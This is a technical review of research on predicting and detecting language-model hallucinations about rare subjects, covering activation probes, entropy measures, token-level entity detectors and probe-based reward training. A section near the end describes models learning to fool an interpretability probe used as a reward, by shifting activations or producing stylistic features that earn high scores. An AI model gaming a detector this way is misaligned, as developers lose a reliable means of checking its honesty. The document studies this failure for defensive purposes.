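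The KEEN score seems to follow what the model has stored more closely than what it can recall. The extra training also made the model worse at answering questions about other subjects. The researchers picked out 85 of these subjects for which average accuracy had fallen from 50% to 24% but the KEEN score had stayed about the same. When they copied the subject's vectors from an intermediate layer to the second-to-last one, bypassing most of the later layers, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The information was still there, but the later layers had stopped using it. A probe at the subject's name may therefore miss many of the retrieval failures that Calderon and colleagues found in commercial models.

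KEEN also tends to overestimate accuracy on the subjects where the model is least accurate, which is a drawback for anyone who wants warnings about rare subjects.

### When the person is known but the fact is not

Pythia-12B correctly answered 67% of 12 questions about George Washington. In a biography, it correctly stated that he was the first president of the United States, but it also stated, falsely, that he was educated at the College of William and Mary. If a sentence begins "George Washington was", the vector at the end of his name is the same whether the next words are "the first president" or "educated at". A warning based on that vector has to cover both statements or neither. (The known-entity latents from the previous section have the same limitation.)

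Models can often recall some facts about a subject but not others. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on 3,669 football players, films, cities and songs. For 1,865 of them, the model recalled at least one attribute and failed to recall at least one other.

### Warnings from the whole question

Tamoyan and colleagues therefore trained probes on single facts instead of whole subjects. The probes read the model's activations at the last token of prompts such as "The city of birth for the player Youri Djorkaeff is", when the model has the complete request and is about to answer. On test data, the AUC was 0.90 for both the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. It was 0.84–0.86 for Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, but only 0.55 for one with 70 million.

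The labels behind these figures come from the model's scores for the right answer, so the figures don't show how well the probes predict wrong answers. A fact counted as known if more of the answer's tokens were among the model's 500 highest-scoring tokens than in the lowest-scoring 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if fewer were. A model that ranks the right city 300th will name a different one, but the fact still counts as known.

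The type of subject also makes the prediction easier. In Gemma 2 2B, most facts about films were known and most facts about players were forgotten. Based on the paper's counts, a rule that used only the type of subject would be right about 65% of the time. The probe was right 82% of the time, which is 17 percentage points better than that rule and 31 better than the paper's random baseline. The probe's accuracy fell to 80% when the name was in quotation marks and to 65% when the prompt began with other facts about the same subject.

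Ferrando and colleagues tested a warning signal against actual mistakes. They searched the latents of a sparse autoencoder for the chat model Gemma 2B IT and read them at the word "model" in the marker that opens the model's turn. They left out refusals, so every remaining answer was either right or wrong. For each latent, they calculated a t-statistic, which is the difference between its average activity before right and wrong answers divided by the statistical uncertainty of that difference. They did this separately for films, cities and songs, and chose the latent whose weakest result across the three was strongest. (They dropped players because the model declined almost all of those questions.)

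On test questions, this latent separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active where information is missing, such as in a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. This suggests that the model represents its own upcoming error somewhat as it represents an undisclosed fact in a news story, although the evidence is only a correlation.

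### How much does waiting for the answer help?

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared the same kind of linear probe before and after the model answered. The tests used five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and factual questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. The average AUC was 0.70 before the answer and 0.76 after it. Kale then trained a before-answer predictor on the after-answer probe's scores instead of on right-or-wrong labels. Its AUC was 0.73, so more than half of the benefit of seeing the answer was available beforehand.

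Graded scores may make better training targets than right-or-wrong labels, which depend partly on luck. If a model guesses the obscure chess player's year of birth correctly, the label marks the question as safe. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) avoided this by having the model answer each question ten times and training the probe to predict the share of wrong answers.

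Their probe also doesn't depend on a single position. It takes a weighted average of the vectors hⱼ at all positions in the prompt:

ĥ = Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ, with αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)

Training adjusts q to give the most informative positions the most weight. On questions from SQuAD, a set based on Wikipedia passages, replacing right-or-wrong labels with error rates raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.78 for Gemma-4-E2B, but only from 0.85 to 0.86 for Qwen3.5-9B. The best before-answer method was on average about 4% worse than the best after-answer method on SQuAD, and nearly 7% worse on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The model may work out the intermediate facts only as it writes, so less of the uncertainty is visible in advance.

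A better probe can help more than waiting until the model has answered. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) add a few trainable vectors to the model's input, usually at the beginning, and train them together with a linear probe. The model's own weights stay fixed. They tested Qwen3 models of three sizes on TriviaQA, school mathematics and medical multiple-choice questions. The table shows the AUC on TriviaQA when both kinds of probe read the activations after the answer.

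| Model | Ordinary linear probe | Prompt Embedding Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The researchers then moved the Prompt Embedding Probes to a position before the answer. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, these probes still did better than ordinary linear probes applied to the finished answer.

This is a strong result for detection, but harder to interpret than an ordinary probe's score, because the added vectors work like an extra instruction and change what the network computes at every later position. A high score therefore shows that the model can be made to produce a warning that a probe can read, not that the warning is present when the model answers normally. The advantage also mostly disappeared on unfamiliar question sets, a problem covered in a later section.

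### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking the model for its confidence is simpler and doesn't require access to its activations. Kale asked models to state, before answering, the probability that they would answer correctly. On factual questions, this confidence predicted correct answers with an AUC of 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models stated their confidence after answering, the figures rose to 0.61 and 0.70. The open models averaged 0.61 before answering, about 0.09 below the probes trained on their activations.

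That comparison favours the probes in two ways. They were trained on about a thousand graded answers per question set, while the models were given none. The instructions also told the models to consider the complexity of the reasoning and the number of steps, which is useful for a mathematics problem but not for recalling a birthday. A better prompt might narrow the gap. Still, Miftakhova and Zaytsev also found that self-assessment before answering did much worse than their attention probes.

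Models may state their confidence poorly because they don't base it on the activations that produce the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined confidence that models stated after answering. It found a weak confidence signal just before the answer, but interventions there did not affect the stated confidence. A richer signal that appeared only after the answer did affect it.

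### The entropy of the next word

Another cheap signal is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 25 possible birth years for the obscure chess player, the entropy is 4.6 bits. For Kasparov, where the model puts 96% of its probability on 1963, the entropy is well under one bit.

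The uncertain token often comes later in the reply. A reply may begin with "He was born in", which the model can predict easily for either player. If the model splits years into two tokens, such as "19" and "24", it will also be almost certain of the "19" for both. The entropy just before the answer would be close to zero whether or not the model had stored the date. A probe at the same position can do better, because the vector may contain information that affects later tokens.

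Averaging over the whole answer avoids this problem, but it requires waiting for the answer and is still a weak predictor. In Kazei's test of Qwen3-1.7B, the typical probability per token was about 0.90 in right answers and 0.86 in wrong ones, with a lot of overlap. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compared several detectors on biomedical questions. The probability of the answer scored 0.66, a probe for correctness 0.72, and semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, 0.76. Generating the several answers that semantic entropy needs takes a lot of computation.

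### How much do the activations add to the question itself?

A probe with a good AUC may be detecting how hard a question looks rather than what the model has stored. A classifier that sees only the text can learn to rate a question about a village council in 1911 as harder than one about the capital of France. To find out what a probe is detecting, researchers have to compare it with such a classifier.

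Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, made this comparison for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They read the vector h at the end of each trivia question and calculated

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ_right and μ_wrong are the average vectors for questions the model answered correctly and incorrectly, and μ is the midpoint between them. The competing classifiers used an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, from a separate OpenAI model. The researchers also asked the models for their confidence.

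Kazei compared probes with the best of several classifiers that used features of the question such as its words and length. Some of these classifiers also used labels for the topic and expected difficulty.

| Study | Model | Questions | Advantage of the probe over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Six models | Trivia | Slightly negative |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Six models | Birth years of notable people | 10–22 AUC points |
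| Kazei | Qwen3-1.7B | Science, history, culture and cinema | 2 percentage points of accuracy |
| Kazei | Qwen3-1.7B | PopQA | 4 percentage points |
| Kazei | Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 25 percentage points |

The probe's large advantage on birth years partly reflects how the methods were trained. Both the probe and the text classifiers were trained on trivia and then tested on birth-year questions, a kind they had not been trained on. The probe's direction carried over to birth years better than the classifiers' rules did, but a classifier trained on birth-year questions might trail the probe by less.

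Kazei trained and tested both methods on the same kind of question, so those figures are a cleaner measure of what the activations add. Each probe's score comes from its best layer, so a margin of a point or two could be chance. The difference between Qwen and Llama is far too large to be chance. Model size doesn't explain it either, because the probe's advantage was only about 6 points for Qwen3-4B, which is larger than the Llama model. Kazei suspects the cause is Llama 3's post-training on when to decline to answer. That is plausible, but two model families are too few to test it.

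Kazei's own set includes 153 obscure questions, which are the most relevant to rare subjects. On these, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was 2.5 points less accurate than the best text classifier, but with so few questions the difference could be noise.

How much a model's activations help predict a wrong answer also depends on whether the comparison is between different questions or between answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined activations early in a model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer. They added little to predictions across different questions once the baseline included question difficulty. They could still help distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, where difficulty is the same for both.

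### The missing test with known training frequency

None of these experiments used facts whose frequency in the training data was known. Gottesman and Geva used page views, Tamoyan and colleagues inferred what a model knew from its output, and Kazei assumed that the answers to the obscure questions were in the training data without counting them. A probe could therefore do well on all these tests mainly by telling famous subjects from obscure ones.

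The OLMo models would allow a stricter test because their training data are public. Researchers could choose facts with about ten relevant documents each, record which ones the model recalls, and train a probe to predict the failures. An AUC near 0.5 would suggest that the probe had relied on frequency, while a high AUC would mean that it could distinguish facts the model can recall from equally rare ones it can't.

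## Can an invented name or date be caught while it is being written?

A probe applied to the question can warn about a reply as a whole, but a long reply may contain dozens of names, dates and numbers. If asked for a biography of the obscure chess player, a model might get his country right but invent his year of birth, two tournament results and the title of a book. A useful detector would mark only those four details.

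Probes that score every token come closest to catching invented names and dates as the model writes them. The best probes catch about 70% of invented details in long texts while wrongly flagging about 10% of correct ones. That is much better than earlier methods, but when invented details are rare, most flags are false alarms. A probe may also flag a wrong date only at its last digits, so a system has to hold some text back or correct it afterwards.

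### Labelling every detail in a long text

To train such a probe, researchers need long texts with the invented details marked. Earlier fact-checking systems split a text into claims and searched for evidence on each one. A single sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches, and because the systems reword the claims, it is hard to tell which tokens in the original were wrong. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) instead labels entities, such as people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and references. Each entity is a string of tokens in the original text, so its label applies to exactly those tokens.

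The researchers had five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, write long answers to questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. The questions asked for as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet, which could search the web, then picked out the entities in the answers and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

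This choice matters for rare subjects. If the obscure chess player was born in 1924 but no searchable page gives the date, the label will be "Insufficient Information" and the probe will learn to flag a true detail. The labels therefore mark details that a web search can't confirm, some of which may be true or may be details the model learned.

To check the labels, Obeso and colleagues had a person independently label 50 entities. The person agreed with Claude on 84% of them, although with so few items the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. For a larger check, they planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. The labelling system caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered details. All the errors it missed were ones it never picked out for checking. Details that a model invents are probably harder to check than altered Wikipedia facts.

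Random mistakes in the labels would make a good probe look worse than it is, but consistent mistakes could make it look better. The same system labelled both the training and test texts, so a probe could learn to repeat its mistakes and still score well. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 test texts, the AUC rose by about 0.01. This is reassuring, though two Claude models may well make some of the same mistakes.

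### A score for each token

The simplest probe gives token i the score

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

where hᵢ is the residual stream vector at that token, σ keeps the score between 0 and 1, and training sets w and b. The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the network, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The model computes hᵢ anyway in order to write the next token, so the score costs almost nothing. The score for a whole detail is the highest score of any of its tokens.

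Training could simply treat every token in an invented detail as wrong. But if a labelled detail reads "born in 2002" and only the year is false, that would teach the probe to flag "born" and "in", which are just as common in true sentences. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two kinds of penalty:

loss = (1 − ω) × Σᵢ aᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

The first sum runs over all tokens and the second over the labelled details s. The label y is 1 for invented and 0 otherwise. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −ln p when y is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when y is 0. The weight aᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled detail and 1 elsewhere, because ordinary words greatly outnumber details. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and later only from the highest-scoring token in each detail.

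Suppose the tokens "born", "in" and "2002" have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If the year is invented, the second kind of penalty is only −ln 0.9, or 0.11, because one high score is enough. Averaging the penalty over all three tokens would give 1.34 and push up the scores for "born" and "in". If the year is right, the second kind of penalty is −ln(1 − 0.9), or 2.3, so the probe has to keep every token's score low.

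A stronger version of the probe also trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices added to the layers before the probe. These adapters change the model's answers. With the adapters from the main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B won only 34% of answer-quality comparisons against the original model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Penalising changes to the model's next-token probabilities raised this to 53% and lowered the probe's AUC by only 0.004.

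### Semantic entropy and other measures of uncertainty

Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with several measures of uncertainty, including the entropy of the next token and semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' measure of how much a model's answers differ in meaning. To apply it to a detail in a long text, the researchers cut the text off just before the detail and had the model write ten continuations. GPT-4.1 grouped the continuations that meant the same thing, putting two together if each implied the other. The semantic entropy is

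H = −Σ_c p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the continuations in group c. (The researchers used natural logarithms, which changes only the units.) If all ten continuations give 1963 as Kasparov's year of birth, there is one group and H is 0. If they give ten different years for the obscure player, H is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Grouping by meaning keeps "1963" and "the year 1963" from counting as a disagreement.

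Semantic entropy suits a short question with one answer. In a biography, a text that stops at "Kasparov was born in" can correctly continue with "1963" or "Baku". If five continuations give the year and five give the city, H is 1 bit even though all ten are correct. Conversely, if a model repeats the same popular wrong answer every time, H is 0 and the error goes undetected. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every detail needs ten continuations and a comparison of every pair.

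The table shows each method's AUC for Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact has general questions that call for long answers. HealthBench has medical questions, which the researchers kept out of the probes' training data, and TriviaQA has short factual questions.

| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next token | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
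| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes' advantage is largest on long texts. They scored far higher on TriviaQA than the probes that read only the question, but their test was easier. Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five, which removed the borderline cases.

Asking the model whether a particular sentence in its reply contained a hallucination also worked much less well on long texts, where the AUC was 0.58–0.68, compared with 0.81–0.89 for trivia answers. On long texts, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long texts. The probes worked about equally well for different types of entity, such as people, dates and organisations. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, a paper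 from December 2025, replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better detection of invented entities.

Other work also found that token probabilities are a poor guide to hallucination in long texts. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, built a test called HalluEntity from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 short units, 15% of them hallucinated. With probabilities from Llama 3 8B, both the probability of the chosen token and the entropy had an AUC of 0.57, barely better than chance (0.5). Both measures gave high uncertainty to names in general, including correct ones such as the film title *A Bronx Tale*.

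The best of the five methods tested, Focus, reached 0.78. It scores only keywords, adjusts for how common each word is, and carries forward uncertainty from earlier words that the model attends to. If a biography has invented a Ukrainian football club, for example, the scores for the club's name and the player's dates there include some of the uncertainty from earlier words.

HalluEntity is a harder test than Obeso and colleagues' in one respect, because the models that supplied the probabilities had not written the biographies. Llama's uncertainty about a footballer's career is only indirect evidence about what ChatGPT knew. The best result *Enoki* (2026) reports on HalluEntity is not much higher, at 0.80, and comes from a system that breaks the text into factual statements and checks each one. GPT-5.2 scored 0.78 when simply prompted to find the errors.

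These numbers are weak evidence about rare subjects in particular. Obeso and colleagues used landmark court cases for their legal questions because models mostly declined to answer about less famous ones, and their biography questions were about notable people. The tests therefore covered little-known details about well-known subjects, and the probes might do better or worse on people the model hardly recognises.

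### Why most flags can be false alarms

At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the right details, the probe with adapters catches 72% of the invented details in Llama 3.3 70B's LongFact answers and 68% in Llama 3.1 8B's. The linear probes catch 65% and 59%. How useful this is depends on how many details are invented in the first place. If r is the share of invented details that the probe catches, f the share of right details it wrongly flags and q the share of all details that are invented, then

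share of flags that are right = rq / (rq + f(1 − q))

The table applies this to 1,000 details with r at 70% and f at 10%.

| Share of details invented | Invented details flagged | Right details flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 70 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 44% |
| 50% | 350 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 87.5% |

If a model invents one detail in fifty, seven out of eight of the probe's flags are wrong, and readers would soon ignore them. For 90% of the flags to be right at that rate of invention, the probe would have to flag only about one in 630 correct details while still catching 70% of the invented ones.

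The last row is more like a biography of an obscure person. If r and f stay the same, flags are most trustworthy where models invent the most, but we can't assume they do for subjects unlike those in the tests. As models improve and invent fewer details, a larger share of the flags from an equally accurate detector will be wrong.

### Does the warning come in time?

Suppose a model is writing "He was born in 1924" and splits the year into the tokens "19" and "24". After choosing "19", the program feeds it back into the network, which computes the vector at "19". This step produces both the probe's score for "19" and the probabilities for the next token. The program therefore gets a token's score just after choosing that token, but before it has to show it to the reader.

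If the score is already high at "19", the program could stop before writing a false year. The "19" itself is almost certainly right, so a high score there would have to reflect that the model is about to guess the rest. If the score rises only at "24", the invented date is already complete.

The training method favours the later warning, because Obeso and colleagues designed the second penalty to concentrate the score on the most informative token. Their example is the final digits of a year. The AUC of 0.87 or 0.90 also uses the highest score anywhere in the detail, so it measures how well a system can detect an invented detail after the model has finished writing it. To know how early a system could act, researchers would need the AUC for the first token alone.

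Waiting for the end of each detail would not slow a chatbot much. In one set of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, half of the labelled details were at most five tokens long, and 90% were at most 13. At 50 tokens per second, holding back 13 tokens delays the text by about a quarter of a second. Some errors need a longer wait because they connect real things incorrectly. For example, "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" contains a real academy and a real year, and is false only if it describes the wrong scientist.

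Once the probe has flagged the year, the system would have to go back to the start of the clause and have the model leave the date out or say that the date is uncertain. Deleting only the year doesn't help, because after "He was born in" the model has to write a year or a place. Picking another year is useless if the model hasn't stored the fact, since the next candidate is no more likely to be right. If the reader has already seen the date, the system can only mark it as doubtful or retract it.

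Stopping an error early could also protect the rest of the text, because the model bases each new word partly on what it has already written. In the HalluEntity biographies, 9% of the first six words in a sentence were hallucinated, compared with 25% of the words in the middle and 36% of the last six. Errors building on each other could produce this pattern, but it could also arise because English sentences tend to put names, dates and numbers near the end.

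### Declining when the score is high

For short questions, the simplest response to a flag is to stop and say "I don't know". Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA's factual questions, using adapters trained to leave the model's behaviour nearly unchanged. If any token's score passed 0.5, the program discarded the answer and declined to respond.

Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With the probe, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. The table converts the published rates for all five models into answers per 1,000 questions.

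| Model | Right, without probe | Right, with probe | Wrong, without probe | Wrong, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |

The probe removed 80–87% of the wrong answers, but it also removed about half of the right ones in three of the models and more than half in Gemma and Qwen. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss of correct answers too large for practical use.

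Whether it is too high depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, Llama 3.3 70B's score falls from 212 to 96 points per 1,000 questions. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, the score rises from −337 to about 1.

The same rule, declining at the first flag, would not work for a long reply. If a reply contains 60 correct details and the probe wrongly flags each with a probability of 10%, the chance that it flags none is about 0.2%, assuming the errors are independent. The system would almost never finish a biography, so in long texts it has to deal with each flagged detail separately.

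### Training a model to correct what a probe flags

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can catch an invented name or date while it is being written. The researchers, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, built it using Gemma 3 12B. They trained four probes, which work in pairs, on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

The first pair of probes monitors the text. One probe finds where each factual detail begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the detail is invented. When this probability is high enough, the system opens a separate context and asks the model to keep, retract or correct the detail. A retraction has to identify the mistake and express uncertainty, while a correction has to replace the mistake with the right fact.

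The second pair of probes grades the result, one scoring retractions and the other corrections. During training, these scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. The researchers multiplied the scores by the original model's ratings of whether the response was readable and on topic. They also steered the model towards a mix of 60% corrections and 40% retractions, since retractions are easier to learn.

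The probes matter here because they are cheap. Using them to reward the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, whereas the researchers estimate that using Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,000.

The complete system reduced invented details by 58% compared with the original model. For every 100 details that the original model would have invented, the reduction breaks down as follows:

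- The trained model invented 10 fewer even without any monitoring.
- Inserting the corrections and retractions into the text as the model wrote it prevented another 35 later in the same reply.
- The corrections and retractions themselves dealt with a net 13.

The largest part of the reduction therefore comes from what happens after a correction. Later sentences no longer build on the invented detail, and the corrections in its text may make the model more careful in general. Much of this doesn't require the new training. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, reports that inserting corrections from the untrained model prevented about 25 later inventions per 100. Without reinforcement learning, monitoring and inserted corrections reduced inventions by roughly 31% in total, a little over half of the full effect.

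The 58% figure also counts a successful retraction as a solved case, although the user still doesn't get the fact. When the trained model wrote an invented detail, the monitoring probes caught it 56% of the time. The model then corrected 22% of the caught details, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. So about 12% of all invented details were corrected, 20% were retracted, and the other two-thirds were missed or mishandled. Retraction is the best possible outcome when the model never stored the fact.

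When the system inserted corrections into the text, 85% of the monitor's flags were right. That share is much higher than in the earlier calculation for texts with 2% or 10% invented details, but this monitor used a stricter threshold, and its questions were collected to draw out invented details. If the ratio of invented to right details were ten times lower and the probes worked equally well, only about 36% of the flags would be right.

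The training barely changed how many factual claims the model made. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 per reply, compared with 63.6 for the original. Gemini rated the trained model's replies better in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. Scores on most standard tests hardly changed, though the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the results, which weakens the evaluation. If Gemini wrongly accepts certain kinds of correction, the reward probes will have learned to accept them too, and the final score will count them as successes. Prasad and colleagues checked many labels by hand, but an independent grader would be more convincing.

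### Does training against a probe spoil it?

A model rewarded for satisfying a detector may also learn to fool it instead of telling the truth. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a LessWrong post about the company's wider plans, warns that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. Developers could then be left with a dishonest model and no means of detecting its dishonesty.

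A model could fool a probe by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects an invented detail, or by writing text that earns a high score for the wrong reasons. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent the first by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The frozen copy reads the trained model's text, so the trained model gains nothing by changing its own activations. The rewards also never depended directly on the monitoring probes.

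Their results suggest that this worked. After training, the reward probes chose the best of 32 candidate corrections about equally well whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model. The monitoring probes also remained useful on the trained model's activations. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might change this, and Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point".

The second route is still open. In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on puzzles that require an equation reaching a target number. A linear probe on the model's activations predicted whether a solution was right with an AUC of 0.98. When they used the probe only to choose among 16 attempts, accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. When they used its score as the reward for further training, accuracy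 fell by 25 percentage points. The model had learned to produce stylistic features that tended to accompany correct solutions.

This probe was more accurate than any of the probes for long factual texts, so high accuracy beforehand doesn't make a probe safe to use as a reward. Freezing a copy of the model might not have prevented the failure, because the frozen copy would have processed text in the same misleading style. Multiplying the probe's score by an exact check of the arithmetic did prevent it. No such check exists for biographies, which is why probes are used as rewards there.

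The two projects differ in model size, task and reward, so the failure in one doesn't refute the success of the other. Goodfire's ratings for readability and relevance may have ruled out some easy tricks. In both projects, the decisive evidence came from an outside check on the finished answers. One used Gemini with web search, and the other used a simple program. Anyone who trains a model this way would need to keep making such checks, since the probe's own scores can't show whether the model has learned to exploit it.

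There seems to be no public account of a commercial chatbot using these probes to catch invented details. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the closest case, Goodfire's work with the Japanese company Rakuten, but those probes look for personal data. Finding a phone number or an address is easier because the text itself usually shows what it is, whereas an invented year of birth looks like a real one.

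## Do detectors read truth or only familiarity?

If a probe flags the obscure chess player's invented birth year but not Kasparov's real one, it may be detecting that the invented year is false, or only that the model has strong associations with Kasparov and hardly any with the other player. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by testing the probe on cases where the model is wrong about someone famous or right about someone obscure.

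Most of the evidence suggests that detectors respond to familiarity rather than truth. They work well when a model guesses without using anything it learned about the subject, and much less well when a strong but false association causes the error. Invented details about rare subjects should therefore be the easier kind of error to detect. But a surname or profession can trigger a strong association even if the person is unknown, and a detector of familiarity may flag rare facts that the model recalled correctly.

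### Errors with and without an association

A model with no information about a woman called Brenda Johnston may write that she was born in Portland. It may also give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago instead of Honolulu, because his name often appears near Chicago's. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* calls the Portland answer an unassociated hallucination and the Chicago answer an associated one.

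The researchers asked two base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of people in Wikidata. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to the end of the prompt. They then measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ), with mᵢ = ½(pᵢ + qᵢ)

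Here P and Q are the probabilities before and after the blocking. If the name made no difference to the answer, JS is 0. An error counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Of Llama's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. The cut-off is high, so some of the "unassociated" errors probably depended partly on the name.

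Inside the network, associated errors looked much like correct recall. The vectors at the name were about as long as for correct answers, but in unassociated errors they were up to about 5% shorter in the middle layers. In unassociated errors, attention also carried less information from the name to the end of the prompt, so the vectors there stayed similar for different people. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.5 at layer 25, compared with 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.) With little information from the name, the vector mostly reflects the wording of the prompt, and the model spreads its probability over many answers.

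The difference in attention is partly a result of the method, because the researchers had used attention to sort the errors. They got more independent evidence by corrupting the vectors at the name and at the end of the prompt. Corrupting these vectors changed the model's output a lot for correct answers and associated errors, but much less for unassociated errors.

The table shows how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama, measured by AUC. The researchers trained separate probes for the two kinds.

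| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Vector at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Comparing five sampled answers also detected unassociated errors better than associated ones, with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.62. The probes' score of 0.69 is too low to rely on but clearly better than chance. So the activations contain some information about whether an association is true that page views and the answer's probability don't. The researchers trained each probe on only 2,000 answers, and more data might improve the score.

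### Is a rare subject the easier case?

The same study suggests that errors about rare subjects are mostly the detectable kind. Of Llama's answers about the people with the fewest page views, 94% were unassociated errors, 1% were associated errors and 5% were correct. For the most viewed people, the shares were 34%, 14% and 52%. Associated errors are therefore mainly a problem with well-known subjects, though unassociated errors were still more than twice as common there.

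But page views alone, which contain no information about the model, reached an AUC of 0.87 on unassociated errors, not far below the best probe's 0.93. So this probe, too, may mostly separate famous people from obscure ones, which would not help someone who asks only about obscure people. Of 1,000 answers about people in the least-viewed group, about 50 would be right. A detector that measured only fame would flag all 1,000 as wrong, so it would be 95% accurate but reject all 50 correct answers.

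Detection also becomes harder if an unfamiliar name has associations. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* tested this with fictional people whose surnames could predict their attributes, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. The surname determined the attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. The detectors had to separate answers about people in the training data from answers about people absent from it, some of whom differed from people in the data only in their middle names. Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but most, including linear probes, did badly when it was 0.9.

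The paper also proves a related result for kernel regression, a simpler learning method that approximates very wide neural networks. Under certain conditions, a learner that fits all its training data and still generalises well becomes almost as confident about new cases as the correlation allows. No fixed confidence threshold below that level can then pick out the new cases.

However, high confidence is reasonable in that situation, because at ρ = 0.9 a guess based on the surname would be right at least 90% of the time for a new person generated by the same rule. The detectors missed that the model had never seen the person, but the answers they passed weren't necessarily likely to be false. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the detectors are meant to flag false answers or answers that lack support in the training data.

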